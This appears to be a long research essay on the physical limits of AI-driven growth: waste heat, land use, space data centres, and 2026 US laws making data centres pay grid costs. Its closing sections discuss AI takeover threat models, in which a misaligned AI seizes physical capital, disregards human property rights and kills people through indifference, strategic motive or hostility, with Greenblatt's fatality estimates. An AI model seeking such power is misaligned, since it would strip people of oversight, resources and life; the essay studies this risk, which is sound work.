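Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have turned into heat anyway. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a field that reflects 20 and absorbs 80. Dark panels over the same field absorb 90 and turn 20 of those into electricity, which becomes heat when someone uses it. The planet therefore gains 10 units of heat for 20 units of electricity. A fusion plant that converted 40% of its heat into electricity would add 50 units of heat to supply the same 20. The advantage of solar shrinks in a bright desert. If the sand reflected 40 units, the same panels would add 30 units of heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, likewise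 treat the panels' darker surface as their only source of new heat.

Balbi and Lingam estimate humanity's present waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. On standard climate estimates, a gas plant that has run for about two years has released enough carbon dioxide to cause more warming than its direct heat will. Direct heat becomes the main concern only if energy use keeps growing after people stop burning fossil fuels. Hein and Rudelle argue in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) that even a carbon-neutral world economy would eventually reach the limit set by direct heat.

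### Boiling in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long exponential growth would take to heat the Earth's surface to 100 °C. Their formula is:

t = (1/r) × ln[(A/D) × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)]

Here r is the yearly growth rate, D is present energy use, A is the solar energy that the Earth absorbs in a year, T₀ is the present temperature, and 373 K is the boiling point of water. The expression in square brackets is the extra heat needed for boiling, as a multiple of the heat people release now. With D at 633 exajoules (EJ) a year and A at about 3.83 million EJ, the logarithm is 10, so the surface would boil after 1,000 years of growth at 1%, or after 67 years at 15%.

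Data centres' electricity demand has grown at about 15% a year, but the figure of 67 years applies that rate to all the energy people use, 633 EJ, which includes fuel for cars, ships and furnaces. That total grew by only 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. Starting from the roughly 1.5 EJ that data centres used in 2024, the same formula gives 107 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also compare the boiling point at the surface with Earth's emission temperature of 255 K rather than its surface temperature of 288 K. Using the surface temperature roughly halves the extra heat needed, but it shortens the time only from 107 years to 102, because heat output growing at 15% a year doubles in under five years.

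They write that collecting solar energy in space is the obvious next step if AI-driven growth continues. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from that step. The paper also lists things that could slow AI's growth first, including expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of human-written text for training.

The physicist Tom Murphy earlier extrapolated the growth of all energy use and found that Earth's surface would become hot enough to boil water in just over 400 years. According to UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources*, he made the calculation to show that past growth can't continue indefinitely, and he doesn't consider the result realistic or a prediction.

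### Dangerous heat comes long before boiling

Climate scientists estimate that the Earth eventually warms by 1 °C for roughly every extra 1.2 watts of heat per square metre. Warming it by 2 °C through direct heat alone would therefore take 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 39,000 EJ a year worldwide. That is 61 times all the energy people use now and about 26,000 times what data centres used in 2024. Data centres' consumption would have to double about 15 times from its 2024 level to reach that amount.

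The time this would take depends mostly on the growth rate and on how much of the economy is growing. These figures assume that all the new energy comes from fuel, not from sunlight:

| What grows, and how fast | 2 °C of direct heating | Boiling at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| All energy use, 1% a year | 410 years | 930 years |
| Data centres, 15% a year | 68 years | 102 years |
| Data centres, doubling yearly | 15 years | 22 years |
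| All energy use, doubling yearly | 6 years | 13 years |

The rows for data centres include only the electricity they use. If the power plants supplying them turned a third of the plants' heat into electricity, the total heat would be three times as great, and dangerous warming would come about seven years earlier at 15% growth. The oceans would delay the warming, since they take decades to heat up fully. But if waste heat doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during a three-year delay.

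Balbi and Lingam's results are consistent with the slowest row. They consider warming of 6, 12 and 42 degrees on Earth-like planets and conclude that growth of about 1% a year could end habitable conditions in under 1,000 years. If the rule of 1.2 watts per degree held up to 42 degrees, which is far outside the range it was meant for, the Earth would warm by that much after about 720 years.

The Earth could bear more waste heat if it absorbed less sunlight. A shade in space or reflective particles in the air could offset the whole 2.4 watts by cutting absorbed sunlight by 1%, if whoever ran the machines were willing to do it. If growth continued, this would only postpone the problem. After six more doublings, the shading would have to block about 65% of the sunlight, and crops would fail for lack of light.

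### Whether AI could save more heat than it makes

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that AI could reduce the Earth's total waste heat by making everything else more efficient. For example, they say that calculating the best routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They expect much larger savings from replacing slow bureaucracies, failed strategies and wars with well-aligned AI management.

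The shipping example is plausible, since even 10,000 tonnes of fuel holds thousands of times more energy than the computing would use. But Zhu and Zhu don't measure savings across society as a whole. They suppose that one joule of computing might eliminate ten joules of waste elsewhere, and their graphs illustrate that supposition without using data. Even perfect efficiency couldn't save more than the 633 EJ a year that people use now, which is less than 2% of the heat needed to warm the Earth by 2 °C. Growth on the scale of Yudkowsky's scenario would far exceed any such saving.

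Zhu and Zhu also warn that the planet could collapse abruptly once its waste heat passes a limit, but they infer this from general theories of complex systems and never give the limit a value. They say the Earth already sheds heat at close to its maximum rate, although by the Stefan–Boltzmann law a warmer planet radiates more. Their claim that stopping growth would contradict the nature of life isn't physics either, and they themselves recommend keeping total waste heat at or below its present level.

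Economists have a better reason to doubt the extrapolations, which is that higher productivity and substitution might relax resource constraints. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) describes a long debate between this view and the view that finite resources constrain growth. Computing has a lot of room to improve, because today's chips release vastly more heat than the physical minimum for erasing a bit of information. Heavy industry has less room, since *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that bulk processes, such as making metals, already use fairly close to the least energy that chemistry allows. An economy could therefore produce far better software with little extra heat, but producing far more steel would release much more.

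### Whether industry could double every year

*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that industry's growth could accelerate once machines can build more machines. It estimates that the number of robots will probably double only one to five times before their growth rate doubles. A reader replied that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. If a set of panels takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels can double no faster than about every eight months. Powering the factory and its robots slows the doubling further.

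The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder estimates how fast 402 American industries could grow together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. He uses government tables that record what the industries buy from one another and the machines and buildings they own. Today there is little point in building factories much faster, because nobody could staff them. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

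In a simplified version of the calculation, an economy has $170 of machines and buildings for every $100 of yearly output left after replacing what wears out. Reinvesting all of that output makes the economy grow at a rate of 59% a year and double in 1.2 years. Binder gets the same rate in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* after allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, with factories running at emergency rates. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take about 2.2 years. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lowers the minimum doubling time to between four and eight months by assuming the economy also uses the fastest-growing production methods.

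The existing economy would need several years to reach such speeds, because it makes few robots and many consumer goods. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years after AGI arrives, and again in another two. Without fossil fuels, later doublings would take nearly two years each. If the whole world's energy use followed that path, it would grow 61-fold in about 14 years, enough to heat the Earth directly by 2 °C. Binder doesn't forecast this, and his analysis of materials stops at an economy ten times today's size.

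Copper shows why that gap matters. People have mined about 800 million tonnes, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy 60 times as large that used copper in the same way would need 48 billion tonnes, at least eight times the estimated total resources. Extracting copper from rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper could take 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, so a copper shortage alone wouldn't stop the growth. But an estimate that assumes fixed production methods can't describe an economy that large.

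Construction time could be a tighter limit. Binder assumes buildings take six months on average to become productive, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Nuclear plants have usually taken much longer. If a power plant took five years to build and capacity doubled every year, builders would need 31 times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Readers of Binder's series also doubt that chip production could expand so quickly. He replies that chips are a small part of the total equipment and that more spending can make up for long delays, but he says he hasn't investigated them in detail.

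Money would be easier to find if robots paid for themselves in weeks, but the early boom could hurt people who had no investments in it. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods in the short run.

Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is between three and four doublings, but total energy use would have to double about six times before the heat became dangerous. Consumer demand therefore explains only part of the growth in Yudkowsky's scenario, unless people find many new uses for material goods. The rest would have to come from something with no natural stopping point, such as an arms race, a struggle for dominance among the owners, or an AI with open-ended goals of its own.

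Binder is not the only source for this result, since Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could replicate themselves. But this is evidence of what a fully automated economy could do, and doesn't show that one is coming. A commenter on Forethought's podcast with Binder similarly objects that his work barely addresses how likely an industrial explosion is. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, and in July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a shift to such growth.

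### Land could run short before heat does

Solar power would avoid most of the heat problem but take up a lot of land. A large solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over the year and including the gaps between panels. Solar farms covering as much land as the world's crops, roughly 15 million square kilometres, would supply about 4,700 EJ of electricity a year, or about 40 times what the world generates now. The industry in Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which solar panels replace most farms, would be roughly this size.

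Data centres would need that much electricity after about 12 doublings from 2024, or 54 years at 15% growth. They would need three more doublings to reach the level that causes 2 °C of direct heating. A solar-powered industry could therefore take up as much land as all the world's cropland while its panels warmed the Earth by only about 0.1 °C, assuming they added half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity, as in the field example.

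Solar farms could replace crops even while deserts have room for panels. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, and solar farms there could supply 25 times the world's present electricity. But farmland is often flat, already has roads and lies close to power lines, and an owner who could earn more from panels than from wheat would have a reason to switch.

A shortage of farmland might matter less if people could make food from electricity. The founder of Terraform Industries, which makes synthetic gas from sunlight and air, suggests in *Radical Energy Abundance* that by 2050 people may be able to produce most of their food on 0.1% of the land.

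A rough calculation suggests that the area could be small. Eight billion people each eat about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If factories could turn a quarter of their electricity into food energy, they would need solar farms covering about 330,000 square kilometres, or 2% of today's cropland. That efficiency is an assumption, and research on synthetic starch, protein and fat is still at an early stage. People would also have to afford the electricity while demand from machines pushed up its price.

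Fusion has the opposite problem, because its power plants would need little land but all their energy would be new heat. Fuel is unlikely to be the limit. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could use, to supply 39,000 EJ a year for about 400 million years. So Yudkowsky's scenario is physically possible if fusion becomes cheap, but only after industry has grown enormously.

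### Moving the computers into orbit

A data centre in orbit could run on sunlight that would have missed the Earth and radiate its heat into space. It would need to send down only signals, so it would add almost no heat to the planet. Beaming its electricity to users on the ground would remove this advantage, because the energy would end up as heat on Earth.

Plans to put AI data centres in space are at an early stage. In April 2026 Nachtrieb and Smith wrote that technology and space companies were drafting them, and SpaceX had applied to American regulators for permission to launch a constellation of them. The application cites the move towards a civilisation that uses the whole energy output of its star, a far larger goal than relieving the electricity grid.

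Cooling a data centre in orbit is difficult, even though space is cold. There is no air or water to carry heat away, as Zhu and Zhu point out, so a satellite must radiate all of it. At 27 °C, an ideal radiator gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A 1 GW data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided radiator, and more if sunlight fell on it. The solar panels to power it would cover another 3 square kilometres if they converted a quarter of the sunlight to electricity. Rockets would have to carry all of this up along with the computers, and failed chips would be harder to replace than on Earth.

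Zhu and Zhu also worry about the heat from the launches. If a rocket burned 1,000 tonnes of methane to carry equipment for 10 MW of computing, the computers would produce as much heat as the fuel in about two months. Launch heat would therefore be small compared with the heat from the computers if the satellite lasted several years.

The number of launches would be a much bigger obstacle. An industry that used 39,000 EJ a year would draw about 1.2 million GW. If it doubled in a year and put that growth into orbit, it would need about 120 million of these launches that year, or nearly four every second. At 15% growth, it would still need more than one every two seconds. Some data centres could move off the grid and into orbit much sooner, but to keep industrial growth from overheating the Earth, machines would have to mine and build most of the equipment in space.

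## Whether people can keep a protected share of resources

Machines could price people out of food and electricity long before their waste heat became dangerous. Noah Smith expects governments to step in before that happens, and Anton Korinek fears a disastrous outcome if they don't. Both rely on something outside the market to protect people, but they leave open whether people can keep a share of energy, land and income that richer buyers can't bid away.

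The measures that might secure such a share differ in how much control over machines and their owners they assume:

| Measure | Harm it addresses | How it works | Who enforces it | What it assumes about human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tariff with minimum payments | Households paying for data centres' lines and plants | The data centre pays for the capacity it reserves, used or not | State regulators, courts | Companies obey court orders |
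| Required power supply | Higher wholesale and capacity prices | The company adds supply to match its demand | Regulators, grid operators | Companies obey regulators |
| Limits at peak hours | Shortages | The data centre uses less when the grid is short | Grid operators | Operators can disconnect a site |
| Planning conditions and pauses | Noise, exhaust, lost water and land | Officials refuse or restrict building | Local and national governments | Officials can stop a builder |
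| Taxes on energy or land | Machines outbidding people | Machine owners can bid less, and the state gains revenue | Tax authorities | The state can make machine owners pay |
| Cash payments | Lost wages | Everyone receives an income | Governments | Voters can keep the payments coming |
| Broad ownership of capital | Lost wages, concentrated wealth | Everyone holds shares they can't sell | Courts | Courts uphold people's claims against powerful owners |
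| Reserved energy or land | Scarce necessities | Everyone has a right to a fixed amount | Governments, if necessary by force | People can keep machines off what is theirs |

### When a data centre leaves early

A tariff is the set of prices and conditions that a utility applies to one kind of customer. Eighteen American states have approved a tariff specifically for data centres, according to Latitude Media. These states are split evenly between Democratic and Republican governors. The median tariff applies to data centres of 50 MW or more.

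Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a line and a substation for one data centre. It plans to recover the money over 20 years, at $15 million a year if we ignore interest. The data centre closes after four years, having paid $60 million. Who pays the other $240 million depends on the contract:

| Terms | Data centre pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum contract | $60 million | $240 million |
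| 12 years, at least 85% of the yearly charge | $162 million | $138 million |
| Same contract, but the company goes bankrupt and the utility holds $60 million of collateral | $120 million | $180 million |
| Liability for all unrecovered costs | $300 million | Nothing |

If the utility has 400,000 other customers, they pay an average of $600 each without a minimum contract and $345 with the 12-year contract. Collateral matters because a developer can put each site in a separate company that owns little else. The loss would be smaller if another large customer took over the connection.

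Ohio provides some evidence that such contracts change behaviour. In 2025 its regulators required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. The requests for power that AEP Ohio was considering then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Minimum payments seem to discourage companies from reserving power they may never need. This makes households less likely to pay for unused equipment, though the drop in requests doesn't show that anyone's bill fell.

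A utility's contract also can't recover the cost of power plants that a whole region has paid for because of an inflated forecast. The US Energy Department wants PJM to address this, arguing that tracking delayed, reduced and cancelled projects would help regulators charge the customers responsible for new generation (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

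### From a voluntary pledge to a binding law

The federal government began with a voluntary promise from the companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026. They committed to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their facilities need and to pay its full cost, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* (2026). Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) declared that these commitments carry out national policy, but Latitude Media thinks the pledge has no real means of enforcement.

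By late July the list had grown to 281 signatories and 23 states. The White House claimed that the pledge covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. That figure appears to measure how much electricity the participants deliver. It doesn't show how much of the cost of data centres their owners have agreed to bear or have paid.

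Congress then considered two competing bills to replace the promise with law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of new power plants and lines, but regulators could have complied by considering the rule and rejecting it. The House passed the bill almost unanimously, but it stalled in the Senate on 30 September, where it won 57 of the 60 votes it needed, with 43 against (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*).

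The rival GRID Savings Act, by the Democratic senator Martin Heinrich, was stricter but narrower. It would make users of 150 MW or more pay up front for upgrades to the transmission network and provide financial security in case their projects failed, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. It would also give authority over these users' connections to the network to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. It didn't deal with the cost of new power plants.

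Anger over data centres and electricity prices helped Democrats win the midterm elections in November, according to HeadTopics' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Later that month the Senate passed a binding rule as part of a much larger bill on energy permits, which Heinrich helped write. The House passed the bill on 1 December. The president signed it as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

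Under the new law, data centres will pay for their share of the existing transmission network and for the extra cost of serving them. Utilities must deduct the extra payments from what they collect from everyone else. Data centres that accept interruptions to their supply will pay less for transmission, but Congress didn't set the discount. Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* (2026) describes these terms, along with a rule that owners who leave remain liable for unrecovered costs. That rule corresponds to the last row of the example, if the owner can still pay.

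Pearce (2026) explains in *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay* that developers must commit to paying for new infrastructure before work on it starts. States may also charge data centres more than they cost to serve and use the surplus to lower other customers' bills.

The law has not yet had time to affect anyone's bill. FERC has until early March 2027 to revise its pricing policy and propose a rule, and then up to a year to finalise it. It's also unclear how large a data centre must be for the rule to apply. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) gives a threshold of 20 MW, whereas Coin Insider reports that the law sets none and leaves FERC to decide who qualifies.

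Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Grid Strategies estimate in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that, under the law, data centres could pay $55 billion towards transmission, $35 billion more than under current policy. This forecast depends on a new policy that FERC has not written yet.

Regional rules are also changing. In June FERC ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for very large electricity users or propose better ones, and all six have now filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that the proposals cover deposits, the cost of network upgrades and limits on use when power is short, but differ by region and leave retail rates to the states. PJM's plan applies to users of 50 MW or more and includes a type of service that PJM can interrupt, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast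 Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). FERC has not yet approved the plan.

### What paying for the grid leaves out

Rules about transmission costs can't stop data centres from raising wholesale prices. If the Texas model described earlier holds elsewhere, making data centres pay for every line they need would still leave households with about two-thirds of the increase in their costs.

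The new law may help with the rest, because federal regulators will require new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra demand or to build their own power supply, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. But a data centre that opens three years before its power plant still pushes up prices for those three years.

xAI, which signed the pledge, supplies its own power with the gas turbines at Southaven, so neighbours need separate protection from exhaust and noise. The best time to get it is before construction. A council can refuse permission unless the developer installs catalytic controls, uses dry cooling or keeps noise below a set level at the nearest home.

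BAAJA makes that kind of protection harder to enforce when a project needs federal approval. Many legal challenges must now begin within 150 days, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). The law also limits who can sue and reduces courts' power to block construction. Congress gave households better protection against paying for data centres, but it also made it harder for some communities to stop the power plants that supply those centres.

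Some governments have paused construction altogether. Singapore, a small country with little room for solar farms, stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It resumed in 2022 with a competition for a limited amount of capacity, and in 2023 it chose four projects totalling about 80 MW. The pause limited growth in Singapore, but developers built many data centres across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. A pause can protect a town's water or a small country's grid, but it does much less to limit the industry's total energy use if companies can build in a neighbouring town or country.

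### Why cash may not be enough

Tariffs and planning rules would do little for people who had lost their wages to machines. The obvious remedy is to give them money, but a payment fixed in dollars can fail when people need it most, so it would have to rise with the price of necessities. The woman in the earlier outbidding example had $30 a day, but her necessities required 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost $40. A payment of $10 a day would close the gap. If the price of electricity then doubled, the payment would have to be $50 a day.

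People can't buy a resource that isn't for sale, even if their payments keep up with prices. Suppose ten people need a total of 200 kilowatt-hours a day, but machine owners hold long contracts for most of the region's power and only 150 reach the open market. Larger payments would raise the price, and the group would still be 50 kilowatt-hours short. Cash would work again if the machine owners sold some of their power, or if high prices led to new power plants soon enough.

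A tax on machines' energy use can lower the price that people pay. The companies in the example could pay up to $2 for a kilowatt-hour, so with a tax of $1 per kilowatt-hour they could bid only $1. A household exempt from the tax could then buy its 20 kilowatt-hours for $20, and the woman could live on her wage. This calculation assumes a fixed supply of electricity. Where producers can build more power plants, a lower price gives them less reason to do so.

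Growiec and colleagues survey taxes of this kind along with other ways to share the income from AI. Electricity is easy to tax because meters already record its use, and owners can't move land abroad to avoid a land tax. They discuss the objection that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so taxing them might raise too little money. That share would probably rise if machines started to outbid people for land and energy, so the tax would raise more money as the danger grew.

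Governments could also reserve some resources for people directly. A right to 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which the holder couldn't sell, would protect that person however high prices rose. Providing this to eight billion people would take about 58,000 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice what the world generates now, but only about 9% of the electricity in an economy that generated 20 times as much as today's.

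Reserving land is harder, because farmland can't expand with industry. People would need roughly the same fields however large industry became, while the rent that solar farms or factories could pay for those fields kept rising. The reserve would therefore cost the owners of industry more every year, giving them more reason to lobby against it. The reserve would also need a limit on total waste heat, because people couldn't grow food on protected fields if the climate became too hot for crops.

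### Sharing the machines

People wouldn't need to rely on wages or welfare if they owned the machines. Growiec and colleagues consider such ownership and a basic income paid for by taxes on capital the most promising approaches. In their model of a fully automated economy, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, and almost none goes to wages. AI software also earns a shrinking share, because it's easy to copy while the hardware it runs on is scarce. A tax on the use of AI models might therefore work for a while and then raise very little.

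In the model, if the government taxes capital income at rate τ and shares the revenue equally, the variance of people's incomes, a measure of how spread out they are, is multiplied by (1 − τ)². Suppose one person earns $100 from capital and another earns nothing. After a 50% tax, with the revenue split between them, they have $75 and $25. The gap between their incomes has halved, so the variance has fallen to a quarter of its original value.

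Broad ownership of capital could provide the same incomes as a basic income but is harder to reverse. With a basic income, a few people still own the capital, and they have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than their profits. Under *universal basic capital*, everyone would own a stake in the capital, and the income from that stake would rise automatically as the economy grew. Growiec and colleagues add that people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

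A shared fund can survive while the payments from it shrink, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half.

Another proposal in the survey, from Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040: Plan A*, combines payments with a limit on growth. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and cap the number of robots and computers it may build. Companies would buy tradable permits for their share of the cap, and the state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would need permits before building anything, the permits would be harder to evade than a tax on profits. Unlike cash payments, the cap could also limit how much energy and land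 machines use. But all the major industrial countries would have to take part, or companies could build elsewhere, as they did in Johor.

These results are mostly about inequality, which is a poor measure of whether people can survive. Growiec and colleagues consider an economy in which AI systems own a growing share of the capital while people trade mainly with one another. Inequality among people might fall in such an economy even as their share of world output shrank towards zero. The model also leaves out land and energy, so we can't use it to work out whether the poorest person could afford to eat.

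The survey sets AI takeover aside because tax rates and share ownership would make no difference after one. If a human economy and an AI economy shared one planet, they might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then ignore human property rights, seize all the physical capital and decide what people received, which might be nothing. Every policy in the survey, and every measure in the table at the start of this section, therefore assumes that people have already avoided that outcome.

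### Whether institutions would hold

The events of 2026 support the view that ordinary politics can protect people. Voters were angry about their bills, and a month after the election Congress imposed costs on some of the world's richest companies. A president who wants more data centres signed the measure. States run by each party had already acted. Property law also protects people, since a farmer who owns her land can refuse to sell it to a solar company at any price.

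Property law protects only people who own something. If a landlord accepted a company's offer for a field, the tenant farmer would have to leave, and the law would protect the company's claim. Local refusals also protect people unevenly, because a well-organised town can push a data centre towards a poorer one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would listen to citizens less once they no longer needed citizens' work, taxes or military service. The vote on BAAJA can't show whether they are right, because the American government still needs all three. It does show that voters have power now, while machines do a small part of the work. The permit rules show that wealthy industries have power too, although ordinary lobbying can explain that without AI.

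People could use the influence they have now to make protections difficult to remove. BAAJA protects developers this way by limiting federal agencies' ability to revoke permits for projects that are running or under construction, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*. A constitution could similarly protect a household's energy or a country's farmland. But judges would still have to uphold the rule and officials would have to carry out their rulings, so it would be more likely to delay a hostile government than to stop one.

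Some evidence should arrive within a few years. It would support the hopeful view if FERC finished its rule on time, data centres that closed early paid what they owed, and the share data centres pay of the grid costs they cause rose well above the 38% that the Cornell study found for 2025. Missed deadlines, growing exemptions, or states weakening their tariffs to attract data centres would count against it.

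None of that would show what happens when governments stop depending on human work. To find out, researchers could compare countries as they automate at different speeds. The fear that institutions will weaken would look exaggerated if governments that drew most of their revenue from machines still raised payments when food and energy became more expensive, and still let towns refuse a power plant. It would look justified if protections eroded fastest where taxes on wages had shrunk most, even in countries with fair elections and strong courts.

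## Whether indifference, strategy or hostility is the main danger

Courts, taxes and property rights couldn't protect anyone after an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems gained effectively all power over what happens on Earth. People would survive only if the AI spared them. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about what would be most likely to kill people. An AI might use up the resources people need because it gave their welfare no weight, kill them because they could resist, or want them dead as an end in itself. No takeover has happened, so every probability in this debate is a guess. But the answer affects prevention, because even slight concern for people might stop an AI from killing them as a side effect, but would do much less to stop it from killing them on purpose.

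### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would kill people, because it could burn living things for energy or freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. He thinks this argument is sufficient, but adds that people who had just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could build another that might compete with the first. That would give the first AI a strategic motive to kill people, so the essay relies partly on strategy as well as indifference.

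Human bodies would be a poor source of fuel. All eight billion hold roughly 4 exajoules of chemical energy, about as much energy as humanity now uses in two and a half days. If an AI's indifference killed people, the cause would much more likely be the loss of sunlight, farmland or a livable climate.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), responds to the claim that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for the Earth. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that could capture all of that light would give up that share of its power by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily pay, but that gives him no reason to. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such gifts, and he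 could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion things.

The comparison shows that an AI wouldn't save people without some reason to, even if saving them would take few of its resources. It doesn't show that an AI would lack such a reason, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate, longer argument. He also expects that some AI would want all that sunlight, because if one escaped and lived off a single solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

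### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of Soares's essay. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he criticises Soares for ignoring how few resources an AI would give up by sparing them. He guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources.

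Keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI. Building as fast as possible would ruin the climate, so the AI would have to slow down or first move people somewhere safe. During the delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies out of its reach. That loss happens over billions of years, so an AI that waited a year would lose less than a billionth of everything it could eventually use.

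An AI would spare people if w > c, where w is the largest share of its resources that it would give up to keep people alive, and c is the share it would have to give up. If w is a millionth and c is a billionth, the AI would be willing to give up a thousand times what is needed. If w is zero, the AI kills people however small c is.

People spend far more on protecting wildlife than a billionth of the world's yearly output, which is about $100,000. Christiano thinks an AI could easily have a similarly minor concern for people, and he thinks Soares and Yudkowsky have never given a good argument that it wouldn't.

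A tiny share can still be a huge amount, however. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred a living Earth to an empty one might still prefer the galaxy. Suppose a man would pay up to $100 to keep the old tree in his garden. If a developer offers him $1 million for the plot, he sells, even if $1 million is a small part of his fortune. His neighbour gives 1% of her income to an animal shelter every year, however much she earns. Christiano's argument works for an AI that, like the neighbour, would give up a fixed share of its resources for what it cares about, but not for one that, like the man, would give up only a fixed amount.

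Soares thinks giving an AI even a tiny amount of lasting concern for people is almost as hard as solving all of AI alignment. In another essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, so a very different mind would probably develop something people wouldn't recognise as kindness. Christiano answers that evolution had no goal of making humans kind, yet they give up more than a millionth of their resources for creatures too weak to demand it. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for behaving kindly, so he sees no reason to be confident that they will be a million times less kind.

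Experiments can't yet settle whether indifference, strategy or hostility is the main danger. Today's models often express concern for people, but none has faced a real choice between people's welfare and vast resources. How an AI behaves while people can still retrain it is also weak evidence of how it would behave if they no longer could.

An AI could also care about people in a way that did them no good. Soares points out that people who decided to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that was fond of something like humanity might similarly replace living people with a version it liked better.

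An AI might spare people for reasons other than kindness. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) suggests that an AI might spare its makers in case it later met other powerful beings who disapproved of killing them. It might also put off killing them because it could never reverse that decision. Soares accepts that an AI might store scans of people's brains to sell to aliens, but most people would probably call that death.

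### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt attached numbers to these arguments in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people on average, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He considers these causes:

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
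|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |

The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which expansion leaves someone alive, so it adds about 4 percentage points. This brings the total chance of extinction to about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about three-fifths of the rounded figure. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the average share of people who die to about 50%.

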